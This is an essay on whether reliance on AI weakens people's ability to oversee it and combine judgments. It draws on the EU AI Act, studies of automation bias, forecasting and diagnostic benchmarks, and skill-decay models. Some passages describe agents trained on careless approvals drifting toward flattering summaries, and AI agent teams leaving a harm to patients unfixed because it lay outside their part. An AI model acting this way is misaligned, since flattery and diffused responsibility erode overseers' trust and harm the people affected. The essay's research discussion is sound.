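A rule can catch many conflicts. If the city makes every report state the barrier's height in the same box on a form, a simple program can compare the entries, and the official's mistake can't happen again. But the next project's reports might disagree about how far the sea will rise by 2080, and the form has no box for that.

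Combined effects are harder to check with a form, because each part can be sound on its own. A barrier makes the land behind it safer, so a planning assistant may reasonably approve new houses there. After twenty years of such approvals, many more people live where a breach would drown them. Nobody would find the error by rechecking the barrier or any single house.

Whether a person needs to combine judgments to stop a system depends mostly on how much harm stopping it could do. When pausing a city's automated flood gates would do little harm, the city can let any operator stop them on a suspicion, even one who doesn't understand the whole system. During a storm, switching off the automatic control could itself flood the city, so the operator has to weigh a strange sensor reading against the forecast and the state of the gates, probably within minutes.

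### What the law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets out what overseers of "high-risk" AI systems should be able to do. It will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The National Law Review lists employment, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the stand-alone uses. The deadline for those uses was 2 August 2026 until the EU amended the Act in July.

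According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, companies must supply a high-risk AI system in a form that lets overseers understand its abilities and limits, notice malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse the output, and to halt the system with a stop button or something similar. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions for police and border control.

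These requirements apply to one system at a time. Even if the Act covered all five of the official's assistants, she could meet every requirement for each one and still approve a barrier whose height differs between their outputs. The power to overrule a system comes closest to requiring her to combine judgments, since she can use it well only by comparing the system's output with what she knows from elsewhere. But Article 14 doesn't specify how she would know when to use that power.

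Under the article, overseers should also remain aware of automation bias, or overreliance. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications of naming this bias in the law. Awareness may not help much, because experiments have found that the bias persists despite training and explicit instructions to verify a system's output.

That finding is part of a broader case against such laws in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), by Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan. Green surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 stressed human discretion, and 7 called for "meaningful" human involvement. He argues that all three approaches assume people can oversee algorithms, which most of the evidence suggests they can't do reliably.

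Some of his evidence concerns checking single outputs. London police using live face recognition judged its matches correct at three times the true rate. American judges often overruled algorithms that estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending, but typically for the worse, by detaining people who would have been released under the algorithm's recommendations. One exception is Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff overrode many of their algorithm's errors.

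In other experiments, when judges, law students and members of the public saw a risk score in simulated cases, they gave risk more weight relative to everything else a judge has to consider, apparently without realizing it. An official with five assistants could make a similar mistake. She has reports on cost and ecology but none on the town downstream, so she will probably give the town less weight.

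Green concludes that requiring human oversight falsely reassures governments about flawed algorithms and shifts the blame for failures to junior staff. He makes a strong case against assuming that adding a person makes a system safe. But he doesn't show that people have become worse at oversight, because hardly any of the studies he cites measured the same people before they started using algorithms. Most of the studies also tested simple scores, which give a person much less to question than a language model that can explain its assumptions on request.

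### Does overseeing AI agents weaken the overseer?

In their position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) make the stronger claim that overseeing AI damages the abilities oversight requires ("oversight degrades the overseer"). They are writing about AI agents, which carry out many steps by themselves and ask their user to approve some of them. The user therefore has to do her own work and supervise the agent at the same time.

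Their argument has four main steps, and the evidence for them varies a great deal.

| Step | Main support | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Agents produce more than people can follow, so people approve actions without examining them | A study of experienced developers who supervise coding agents, and developers' own accounts | Direct |
| Long use of AI weakens skills that oversight needs | The Polish colonoscopy study, brain recordings of essay writers, surveys | Direct for some uses of AI, analogy for overseeing agents |
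| People who mostly watch lose track of the situation and cannot take over | Bainbridge's argument about industrial plants, and a 1995 study of automation by Endsley and Kiris | Analogy |
| Developers train agents on careless approvals, and the agents become harder to oversee | Research showing that people prefer chatbots that flatter them | Prediction |

The evidence about approvals is the most relevant. Shipi Dhanorkar, Samir Passi (also an author of the position paper) and Mihaela Vorvoreanu found that developers took shortcuts. For example, they treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed code was correct if it passed its automated tests. The developers also felt distant from code they were supposed to review. But this only shows how people oversee agents now. They may have examined code less closely because they were tired or busy, and might still be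 able to do it well with more rest and time.

The claim that overseeing agents erodes people's skills needs evidence from before and after they start, and none of the studies cited for it followed people who oversee agents. The colonoscopy study comes closest, but spotting growths is a very different skill. Mitchell and colleagues have good evidence that people oversee agents poorly, but only suggestive evidence that overseeing agents makes them worse at it.

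Mitchell and colleagues' argument ends with a warning about a possible feedback loop. If a company counts each approval as a sign that its agent did well, and tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour smooth summaries over ones that invite questions. People would then examine the agent's work even less. This is plausible because training on users' ratings can produce flattery, but nobody seems to have measured such a loop in deployed agents.

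They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorize while it works, and that agents are improving faster than researchers can study their effects. The comparison is fair, but they may underestimate how far people can adapt. In the Chinese schools, the loss associated with AI use shrank considerably within about two years.

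The kind of work agents leave to people gives their argument some support. Approving one action at a time means checking one output, the task that needs integration least. A developer who approves two hundred small changes in a day gets almost no practice at judging what they do together, even if she reads each one carefully. The official with five reports is better off in this respect because she at least has all the parts in front of her when she decides.

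### Machines that combine evidence well

The main counterargument is that AI may combine judgments better than people do. If so, a decline in this human skill would matter about as much as a decline in long division. Two results from late 2026 support this argument.

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares professional forecasters with AI systems. Forecasters find evidence, weigh it and commit to a probability, which is a good part of combining judgments. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by 0.26 points per question, a difference far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points.

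Four of the ten professionals still outscored every AI system, but few officials forecast as well as a Metaculus professional. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* draws a similar conclusion from a separate benchmark. Superforecasters are people with exceptional forecasting records.

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents act as a panel of doctors. They question a simulated patient, order tests, debate the possible diagnoses and settle on one. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for physicians who could consult reference works. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 per cent for the system and 47 per cent for the physicians.

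MAI-DxO had to choose what to ask and when to stop, whereas the judges in Dawes's studies were given their cues. It did well at parts of combining judgments that simple formulas leave to people. It is also a coordinating agent, and it worked without a person above it to combine judgments.

The comparison somewhat favored the machine. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, notes that specialists or teams normally handle such hard cases, but the study tested only general practitioners and general internists. It also says that much of the improvement came from better underlying models, and that the panel arrangement increased it further. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the simulation did not establish how patients would fare, and a hospital study is planned. Still, a gap of 47 percentage points is large, and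 specialists might not close all of it.

### When every agent does its own part

A panel of AI agents can fail much as the official did. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers. All the agents in a team ran on the same Claude model from Anthropic.

One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. To catch 95 per cent of them, the program had to treat at least 27 people, which costs at least

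(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445

per patient. The agents couldn't meet both goals, so they had to choose between lives and money.

The teams made worse choices for the patients. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The share dropped by about 35 points with two other models and hardly at all with the two least capable. But more capable models don't always make worse teams. When the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap between teams and single agents, at 3 points.

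Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, so they less often discovered that it missed sick patients. Those that discovered it were less likely to fix it, since the fault usually lay outside their own part. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. Once the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. On the news task, the same behaviour explained much less of the gap.

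The researchers then tried to fix the teams. Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. Naming one agent as safety lead, with responsibility for the finished program and permission to change any part of it, worked much better. The share of sepsis cases caught was about 26 percentage points higher than with an ordinary team, and about 32 points higher when the manager also provided a written safety specification.

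These results show that dividing a task among capable agents doesn't guarantee that anyone examines the whole. They don't show that a person has to do it, because the safety lead was an AI agent. If anything, the study suggests that an AI system can judge combined effects when that is clearly its job. The study also used single agents as its standard of good behaviour, though they were making a trade-off that has no agreed right answer.

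### What good answers do not prove

The main weakness of the reply from accuracy is that some decisions have no right answer. People can check a forecast against what happened and a diagnosis against what the patient turned out to have, but they have no such check for a decision about how much to spend on catching one more case of sepsis. A system trained to put the city's budget far ahead of its residents' safety could predict river levels as accurately as any other, so nobody could detect that priority from its forecasting score.

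People often discover what they want only when they see what they would have to give up, so they can't always state their aims in advance and leave the rest to an AI system. An official choosing a flood barrier may think she wants the cheapest safe one until she learns it would destroy a salt marsh. An AI system can lay out that choice for her, probably better than she could herself. She still has to understand how the considerations bear on one another, or she is only approving somebody else's priorities.

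Conflicts between reports do have right answers, so machines have a better claim to that task. The difficulty is how to check them. Suppose one AI checker misses 10 per cent of conflicts and the city adds a second that also misses 10 per cent. If their misses are unrelated, both miss only 1 per cent. If the misses have a correlation *r*, the share that both miss is

0.1² + *r* × 0.1 × 0.9

With *r* at 0.6, that is 6.4 per cent, so the second checker adds much less than it seems to. The official is a much weaker checker than the second machine, but adding her instead would leave only 4 per cent if, as in the earlier example, she finds 60 per cent of conflicts and her misses are unrelated to the first machine's.

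She keeps that advantage only while she finds more than 36 per cent of conflicts. If years of delegation reduced that to 20 per cent, the city would do better with the second machine. The figures are invented, and they favour her in one respect, because people and machines tend to find the same cases hard. She will also miss more if she reads the machine's all-clear before she starts. A city might reduce *r* somewhat by using a model from another company.

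The study of AI teams is weaker evidence for shared errors than it first appears. Reviewers running on the same model as the programmers helped little, as we would expect if they shared the programmers' errors. But a safety lead running on that same model did help, so many of the reviewers probably could have found the problem but didn't treat it as their responsibility. At Metaculus, a team of all 274 AI forecasters did about 12 points worse against the professionals than the ten best did, but weak members could explain that gap without any shared errors.

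Metaculus can rank its forecasters because hundreds of questions resolve every season, and a hospital learns within weeks whether many of its diagnoses were right. The city can't build a similar track record for the AI system that combines its reports on a barrier, so it has to rely on the system's performance elsewhere or on someone who can examine its reasoning.

### Can an institution do the combining?

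A group can combine judgments instead of one person. No minister in a cabinet understands every department's business, and a judge may know nothing about bridges before hearing a case about one. Cabinets and courts still reach decisions that draw on more knowledge than any one member has.

Courts, cabinets and public hearings combine judgments partly by dividing the work into narrower tasks. In court, each side has a reason to look for what the other has left out, so the judge doesn't have to find every gap herself. In a cabinet, the finance minister objects when another department's plan costs more than the budget allows. If the city holds a public hearing on the flood barrier, someone from the next town downstream can ask where the water will go without having read five reports, because she only needs to know that her own street floods.

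Green's alternative to individual oversight is similar. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify the choice in writing and show by experiment that its staff can oversee the algorithm. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. He points to Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. Where a decision follows clear rules and the algorithm has proved trustworthy, he would rely mainly on the algorithm, because too much human involvement could make the decisions worse. People would use their judgment to choose aims and systems, when they have time for it, and the person at the screen would have less to judge.

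However, institutions can also repeat the official's mistake on a larger scale. Advisers who each hold part of the answer often fail to pool what they know, as the experiments on hidden profiles showed. Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to use a risk score in sentencing as long as it informed sentences without determining them. Green argues that this makes little sense, because a score can improve sentences only if it changes some of them. The court listed the score's benefits and dangers but never reconciled them.

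Responsibility can spread as thinly among people as among AI agents. After Detroit police arrested an innocent man because of a false face-recognition match, the police chief and the companies behind the software both blamed the officers who used it. The chief had said that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Each could point to somebody else's part in the arrest, although people well above the officers had decided to use such a system.

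Institutions are therefore better at finding gaps than mismatches like the one between the two barrier heights. Residents of the downstream town will complain about being left out, but no similar group will complain that two reports differ by half a metre. An institution catches such a mismatch only if a person or AI system has both the job of comparing the parts and the ability to do it.

Much also depends on whether the members still think separately. A hearing works because the engineer, the finance department and the neighbours bring different knowledge and want different things. If all of them ask the same AI model to read the plans and draft their objections, they may miss the same problem, and their agreement will look as if each had checked the plans independently.

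## Could the loss build up over careers and generations?

An institution can combine judgments only if some of its members can, and those members eventually retire. If AI tools weaken this ability a little each year, the loss could build up. Experienced officials would practise less and lose some of their skill, and newcomers who had the tools from the start might never acquire it. Weaker officials would then delegate more and get even less practice. Eventually everyone who knew how well the city used to combine reports would have left, so nobody could judge the decline.

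No one has observed this whole sequence. A simple model can at least show how large the effect might become and which assumptions matter.

### Ten years with less practice

The numbers in this model are invented. Skill at combining judgments runs from 0 (none) to 1 (the level of someone who has always done it herself). Each year,

skill next year = 0.9 × skill now + 0.1 × share of practice kept

If AI tools do 70 per cent of the combining, people keep 30 per cent of the practice. An expert's skill falls from 1 to 0.93 in the first year, a drop she might not notice, and to about 0.54 after ten years. A newcomer's skill rises from 0 to about 0.20 in ten years, compared with 0.65 if she had done all the combining herself.

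With *k* for the share of practice kept and *s* for the starting skill, skill after *t* years is

*k* + (*s* − *k*) × 0.9^*t*

The second part shrinks towards zero, so the expert and the newcomer both end up at *k*, which is 0.3 here. This result depends mainly on the assumption that people's skill eventually equals the share of practice they keep. The 0.9 only determines how fast they get there. If a few cases a year were enough for people to maintain their skill, the loss would be much smaller.

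The formula also assumes that people forget as fast as they learn. Each year, practice adds 0.1 × *k* × (1 − skill), and disuse removes 0.1 × (1 − *k*) × skill. In the second row of the table below, the disuse rate is 0.02 instead of 0.1. In the third row, both rates are 0.1 again, but directing the tools counts as half as good as practice, which raises *k* from 0.3 to 0.65.

| Assumption | Expert after ten years | Newcomer after ten years | Both in the long run |
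|---|---|---|---|
| 30 per cent of practice kept | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| The same, but people forget one fifth as fast | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.68 |
| The same as the first row, but directing tools counts as half practice | 0.77 | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| All practice kept | 1.00 | 0.65 | 1.00 |

Slower forgetting protects experts but hardly helps newcomers, because they have little skill to lose. Never-skilling, or failing to learn the skill in the first place, could therefore be a serious problem even if deskilling is slow. Newcomers benefit more if directing AI tools gives them practice in combining judgments. An official who compares the reports of five scoped assistants may get almost full practice, but she may get hardly any if she only approves a general assistant's recommendations.

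The model also overstates the benefit of practice. Dawes's experts had years of practice and still weighed information worse than simple formulas did. Losing practice doesn't weaken any part of integration that practice doesn't teach.

### When weaker skill leads to more delegation

So far the official has delegated the same share every year. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, let that share change with her skill. They write θ for a person's skill, *p* for the share of tasks she delegates and θₐ for the AI's skill, all between 0 and 1. Skill and delegation then change at these rates:

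dθ/d*t* = θ(1 − θ)[(1 − *p*)(1 − θ) − Δ*p*θ]

d*p*/d*t* = κ*p*(1 − *p*)[(1 − θ)² − (1 − θₐ)²]

The square brackets in the first equation contain a gain from practice and a loss from disuse, much as in the simple model, and Δ sets how strong the loss is. In the second, (1 − θ)² is the person's expected error and (1 − θₐ)² is the AI's. She delegates more when her error is larger than the AI's and less when it is smaller, and κ sets how quickly she adjusts. The factors in front of the brackets keep θ and *p* between 0 and 1.

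If *p* stays fixed, everyone ends up at the same skill level, wherever they start. If *p* can change, people end up either fully skilled and delegating nothing, or unskilled and delegating everything.

Small differences can decide whether a person gradually loses her skill or perfects it. Suppose Δ is 2 and the AI's skill is 0.5. A person whose skill is also 0.5 is exactly on the boundary between these outcomes if she delegates a third of her tasks. She loses her skill if she delegates slightly more than that and perfects it if she delegates slightly less. When the AI's skill is 0.8, even someone who matches it starts to lose her skill once she delegates more than a ninth of her tasks. Better AI therefore makes losing the skill more likely. Beginners are more vulnerable than experts because they cross the boundary with less delegation.

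Huang and Vishnoi also prove that AI can improve people's results at first and still leave them worse off later than if they had never used it. But their proof assumes that someone who practises alone eventually becomes perfect and that the AI never does. If people level off below the AI, as Dawes's experts did below his formulas, the proof doesn't apply.

The bad outcome is also less extreme if people learn from the AI's work. When that learning is as strong as the forgetting, they end up with half the AI's skill instead of none. Huang and Vishnoi explain how researchers could fit their model to real people, but they present it as a guide to what could happen and have not estimated how likely it is.

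In the model, people also see how well they and the AI perform. The official rarely sees this, so she will delegate based on her impression of the AI. The more that people overrate the AI, the more of them end up in the bad outcome.

### Who would notice?

*AI as Teammate* (2026), which concerns medical training, describes deskilling as the easiest kind of loss to detect, because earlier assessments showed the person was competent. That is true of medical students, whose teachers test them regularly. But few cities have tested whether their officials can find a conflict between two reports, so most have no earlier scores for comparison.

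Comparing colleagues would not do much to reveal the loss either, because after thirty years in the simple model the former expert is at 0.33 and the former newcomer at 0.29, so neither would stand out. Jacob Sherson, who directs a research centre on combining human and machine intelligence at Aarhus University, predicts in Communications of the ACM's *The AI Deskilling Paradox* that deskilling "will be visible only in hindsight". That is too pessimistic if someone starts testing now, since even a late first score gives a baseline for later ones.

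### Are fewer newcomers getting a start?

Newcomers can't learn judgment on the job if nobody hires them. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that companies are likely to give AI agents the tasks junior staff learn from, and that people could end up able to delegate work but unable to judge the result. A junior planner, for example, learns which figures depend on which by drafting the dull sections of twenty reports.

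The best current data on hiring come from the American payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) tracked between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month at firms that use ADP. From November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the others. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in the others. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

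Young people's employment fell mostly because employers hired fewer of them, not because employers lost more of them. The fall was concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to automate tasks. Employment was flat or rising where people use it mainly to support their own work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues stress that they have not shown that AI caused the gap. Some of it opened before ChatGPT came out, it shrinks when they account for education, and it is smaller in national surveys. The New York Fed's *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026) casts more doubt on an AI effect. It reports that advertisements for AI-exposed jobs started falling behind others before ChatGPT's release, and that this gap stopped growing after 2023. Within those occupations, advertisements for junior and senior jobs moved roughly in parallel.

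The two results can both be right, since firms may advertise junior jobs that they are slow to fill. Employment matters more than advertisements for the supply of future overseers. But a young person who doesn't get a job in an exposed occupation may well get one elsewhere and learn to weigh conflicting evidence there.

The number of Americans studying computing, which prepares many of the people who check AI systems, has also fallen. The National Student Clearinghouse's *Clearinghouse Enrollment Insights*, which draws on colleges' records, reports that enrolment in computer and information sciences fell by 8.4 per cent at four-year institutions and 11.2 per cent at two-year ones between spring 2025 and spring 2026. Enrolment in the health professions rose by 6 to 7 per cent.

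AI is only one likely reason for the decline. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, reported that the earlier drop in autumn 2025 was also due to fewer international students, and a researcher at the Clearinghouse told the station that AI had also influenced students' choices. These figures don't measure skill. A smaller class might be just as capable, and someone who switches to nursing will get plenty of practice at combining uncertain information. The decline matters for oversight only if it continues long enough to leave too few people who understand the systems.

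### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that a much larger loss is possible, in which people lose control of society step by step without any AI system seizing power. In their view, economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they depend on people. A government that needs taxpayers, soldiers and skilled workers has reason to educate its citizens and keep them reasonably content. Governments that live off oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to answer to them less. If AI did most of the work, many more governments could be in that position.

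Citizens could still vote and consumers could still choose what to buy, but their choices would have less influence. Companies that insisted on close human oversight would lose business to faster rivals, and countries would face similar pressure from each other. People also could not rely on one part of society to correct another. For example, if the state supported everyone who had lost a job to AI, citizens would depend on it for their income while it no longer depended on their taxes.

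People could lose influence in this way even if their judgment stayed fully intact, because nobody needed it. But Kulveit and colleagues also describe how expectations alone could weaken skills. When firms and workers expect AI to take over a task, they have less reason to invest in people who can do it, even if AI can't do it yet. The shortage of skilled people then increases the need for AI. Students who avoid computing because they expect AI to write the code could be an early case. In the simple model, newcomers would then lose practice before the tools arrive.

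They also imagine politicians who still officially make the decisions but ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. This is the official's situation on a national scale, with a general assistant instead of five scoped ones.

The argument rests on incentives and historical comparisons, and nobody has yet measured such a process. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking measures such as the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Progress since 2025 has made that assumption more plausible, but it is harder to accept that people would fail to notice or be unable to act together. The European Union has written human oversight into law, which suggests that governments don't just follow these incentives,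 although it has postponed the rules.

### Judgments that people hand to a chatbot

Some people already hand over judgments that only they can make. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and the other two co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. To protect privacy, the researchers had AI models read and rate the conversations.

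They looked for three risks: that a user would come to believe something false, let the AI make her moral judgments, or let it make personal decisions that should reflect her own values. Severe cases of each were rare, occurring in between one in ten thousand and one in a thousand conversations. A hundred million conversations a day would still include at least ten thousand severe cases of each kind.

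Moderate or severe cases made up roughly 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, roughly 5 per cent of those about health, and less than 1 per cent of those about software. The researchers were looking for decisions about values and filtered out purely technical work, so the low figure for software doesn't show that programmers keep their judgment.

In the worst cases, users asked what to say to a partner, sent the AI's words unchanged and came back for the next one. Some said they couldn't think for themselves. Users usually asked for the AI's verdicts and instructions, and rarely challenged them. A few later regretted sending a message and wrote things like "it wasn't me".

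Sharma and colleagues also looked at whether users reward an AI for taking over, using a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of positive ratings than average, but the share was lower when users had acted on the AI's advice and showed signs of regret. A company that trained its AI only on such ratings could therefore encourage people to hand over more. The researchers tested one of the models that Anthropic uses to predict which answers people will prefer, and found that it neither strongly encouraged nor discouraged answers in which the AI takes over.

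Between late 2024 and late 2025, risky conversations also became more common among those that users rated, even within the same topics. But the increase may be because people became more willing to share personal problems, or because different people started rating their conversations.

None of this shows that anyone lost an ability. The researchers saw only single conversations and could not follow users over time or test them without AI. They also don't treat every lost skill as disempowering. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is no less able to live by her own values. They would count the loss of a skill she needed to see the world accurately or act on her values. Combining judgments is such a skill when the decision is about what matters most to her, and perhaps less so when it is about the height of a flood barrier.

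### Writing, specialists and bureaucracy

People have used tools to take over mental work many times before, and have usually gained from it. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of an Egyptian king who warned that writing would make people forgetful. The king was probably right that people would memorize less. But writing also made it easier to combine information, because readers can compare two written accounts line by line, which is very hard to do from memory.

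People lost more skills to specialisation. Hardly anyone today can build a house, set a broken bone and argue a case in court. But specialisation also created jobs for people who combine what specialists know, such as architects, family doctors, editors and judges.

In the simple model, a city can keep some experts by concentrating practice in a few people. If ten officials each keep 30 per cent of their practice, all ten end up at a skill of 0.3. If three of them do all the combining and the other seven do none, the average is still 0.3, but the city has three full experts. A society doesn't need everyone to be good at combining judgments, as long as it knows who is good at it and asks them.

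AI may create new roles of this kind too. *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI* (Rousse and Scapini, 2026) argues that directing AI systems and answering for their work is becoming a form of expertise. It gives the example of IKEA, which retrained about 8,500 call-centre workers as interior-design advisers when an AI assistant began to answer routine questions. An adviser has to consider a customer's taste, budget and room together, so these workers probably combine more judgments than before. But Rousse and Scapini doubt such expertise will last, because people have usually developed the judgment it requires in the junior jobs that AI may be eliminating.

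The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers would question whether people lose anything when they rely on tools. In their 1998 paper *The Extended Mind*, they imagine Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down everything he needs to remember. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in his notebook, as other people would recall it from memory. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook is part of his mind because he always has it with him, can use it easily and trusts its contents without checking.

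On this view, the official and her assistants could form one mind that combines judgments very well. Testing her without them would be like taking away Otto's notebook and concluding that he had never known the address. This is a serious objection to treating unaided performance as the true measure of ability. What she can do without the tools matters little if they are always there and always work.

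But Otto wrote the notebook himself and accepted each entry as he wrote it, whereas the official has never considered most of what a general assistant tells her. A developer can also replace the model behind the assistant overnight, while nobody else can rewrite Otto's notebook that way. And Clark and Chalmers count a tool as part of her mind only if she trusts it without checking. The more closely an assistant fits that description, the less she is overseeing it, because overseeing a tool requires being able to doubt it.

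In the earlier cases, people also still combined the judgments at some point, as when readers compared the texts or judges weighed the experts' opinions. That may no longer be true with a general assistant or a coordinating agent. When machines took over weaving and arithmetic, people moved up to higher-level jobs, but they would have no such jobs to move up to if AI systems also filled the new roles that involve combining judgments.

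Before AI, people may also have had reason to question the aims of what they relied on. A notebook has no aims, but experts have interests of their own. A lawyer may drag out a case for the fees, and a builder may recommend the most profitable repair. Societies have managed these conflicts of interest with second opinions, professional rules and lawsuits, all of which need someone who can weigh one expert's word against another's.

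Bureaucracy is the least reassuring precedent. It splits decisions among offices that each apply their own rules, and sometimes nobody combines the results. Rousse and Scapini quote the philosopher Hannah Arendt, who wrote that in a fully developed bureaucracy "there is nobody left with whom one can argue". Kulveit and colleagues point out that in practice officials use their discretion to soften the rules. A clerk who sees that two departments have given a family contradictory orders can call the departments. An AI system could do the same, perhaps more reliably, but only if its developers gave it that job and it cared about the family's problem as the clerk does.

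## What keeps the ability to combine judgments alive?

A city that worries about losing this ability can protect its decisions, its people's skill or both, but a measure that helps one may not help the other. A program that compares the heights in all five reports would stop the official from approving another mismatched barrier without giving her any practice at finding mismatches. A monthly exercise with old planning files might keep her in practice, but it wouldn't improve the decision she has to make today. Researchers have tested several ways to improve decisions, but nobody seems to have tested whether any of them preserves people's unaided ability to combine judgments.

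### Judging separately from the AI

Usually an AI system gives advice and a person then decides. Berger and colleagues propose an alternative, the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI system answer the same yes-or-no question without seeing each other's answers. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who also gets no AI advice, breaks the tie.

Berger and colleagues compared the two arrangements using more than 41,000 decisions from ten existing datasets, on matters such as skin cancer and fake videos. They worked out what the tree would have decided and found it more accurate than people with AI advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points when they pooled the results. The tree needed a tiebreaker in 22 to 49 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset.

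Suppose each person is right with probability *p* and the AI with probability *a*, and their errors are unrelated. The tree is then right with probability

*pa* + *p*²(1 − *a*) + *p*(1 − *p*)*a*

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. In the second, only the first person is right and the tiebreaker sides with her, and in the third, only the AI is right and the tiebreaker sides with it. If *p* is 0.7 and *a* is 0.8, the total is 0.56 + 0.098 + 0.168, or about 83 per cent, better than either alone. They would need a tiebreaker in 38 per cent of cases.

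In practice, the errors are related. Tiebreakers sided with the first person in only 47 per cent of cases where that person was right and the AI was wrong, but sided with the AI in 71 per cent of cases where the AI was right and the person was wrong. At those rates, accuracy in the example falls to just under 80 per cent, no better than the AI alone. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) had already reported a similar result in six datasets. The tree beat a majority vote of three people by up to 10 points, but the AI alone always beat the tree.

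Compared with ordinary AI advice, the tree was about 10 points more accurate when the AI was right and about 12 points less accurate when it was wrong. The tree was more accurate overall because the AI was right 77 per cent of the time. It therefore makes most sense where the law or public trust requires a person to approve the decision.

Having a second official break ties between the first official and an AI system is a poor way to find conflicts between reports. Suppose each official independently finds 60 per cent of conflicts and the AI independently finds 90 per cent. If only the AI finds a conflict, a second official who misses it will side with the first, so this method catches only 79 per cent of conflicts. If the first official and the AI could each point out the conflicts they found, they would together catch 96 per cent, because a conflict is easy to confirm once someone has found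 it. Voting suits questions such as whether a mole is cancerous, where nobody can settle the answer just by pointing something out.

The tree may help preserve skill more than it helps with this kind of decision, because the first person judges every case without help. Berger and colleagues suggest that it could protect human thinking from too much AI influence, but they did not follow anyone over time.

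### Scoring each part before deciding

Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony proposed the mediating assessments protocol, a way to structure large decisions, in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2019). It addresses people's tendency to form an impression early and then interpret later facts to fit it.

In 1956, Kahneman had interviewers in the Israeli army score recruits separately on six traits, such as punctuality and sociability, instead of giving one overall rating. The average of the six scores predicted performance better than the old intuitive ratings. An intuitive judgment was also useful if interviewers made it after the scoring, and combining it with the average predicted performance best.

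To use the protocol for the flood barrier, the city would first choose a handful of questions, such as whether the barrier would hold and whether the city can afford it. Someone would then rate how strongly the evidence in each report, taken alone, supports or counts against the barrier, ignoring how important the report's topic is. Nobody would discuss the overall decision until all the ratings were complete. The official would then weigh the ratings in her head. Kahneman and his colleagues advise against fixed weights, partly because executives reject them and partly because the criteria may interact.

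The protocol would make it harder for one glowing report to influence how the official reads the other four. But like adding up scores, it would not have caught her mistake. Both mismatched reports would get high ratings, and the rule that keeps the ratings independent would stop the raters from comparing the reports.

Kahneman and his colleagues recommend assessing make-or-break questions first, so the city could fix this by starting with "Do all the reports describe the same project?" Answering that would require reading across the reports, so the official would also practice the step she missed.

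The evidence for the protocol comes mostly from hiring. A venture capital firm that adopted it said the protocol saved time and improved several investment decisions, but Kahneman and his colleagues expected measuring its effects to take years. Written ratings might also help people learn by letting them go back after a bad decision and see which assessment was wrong. That works better for a firm that makes dozens of investments than for a city that builds one barrier.

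### Committing to an answer first

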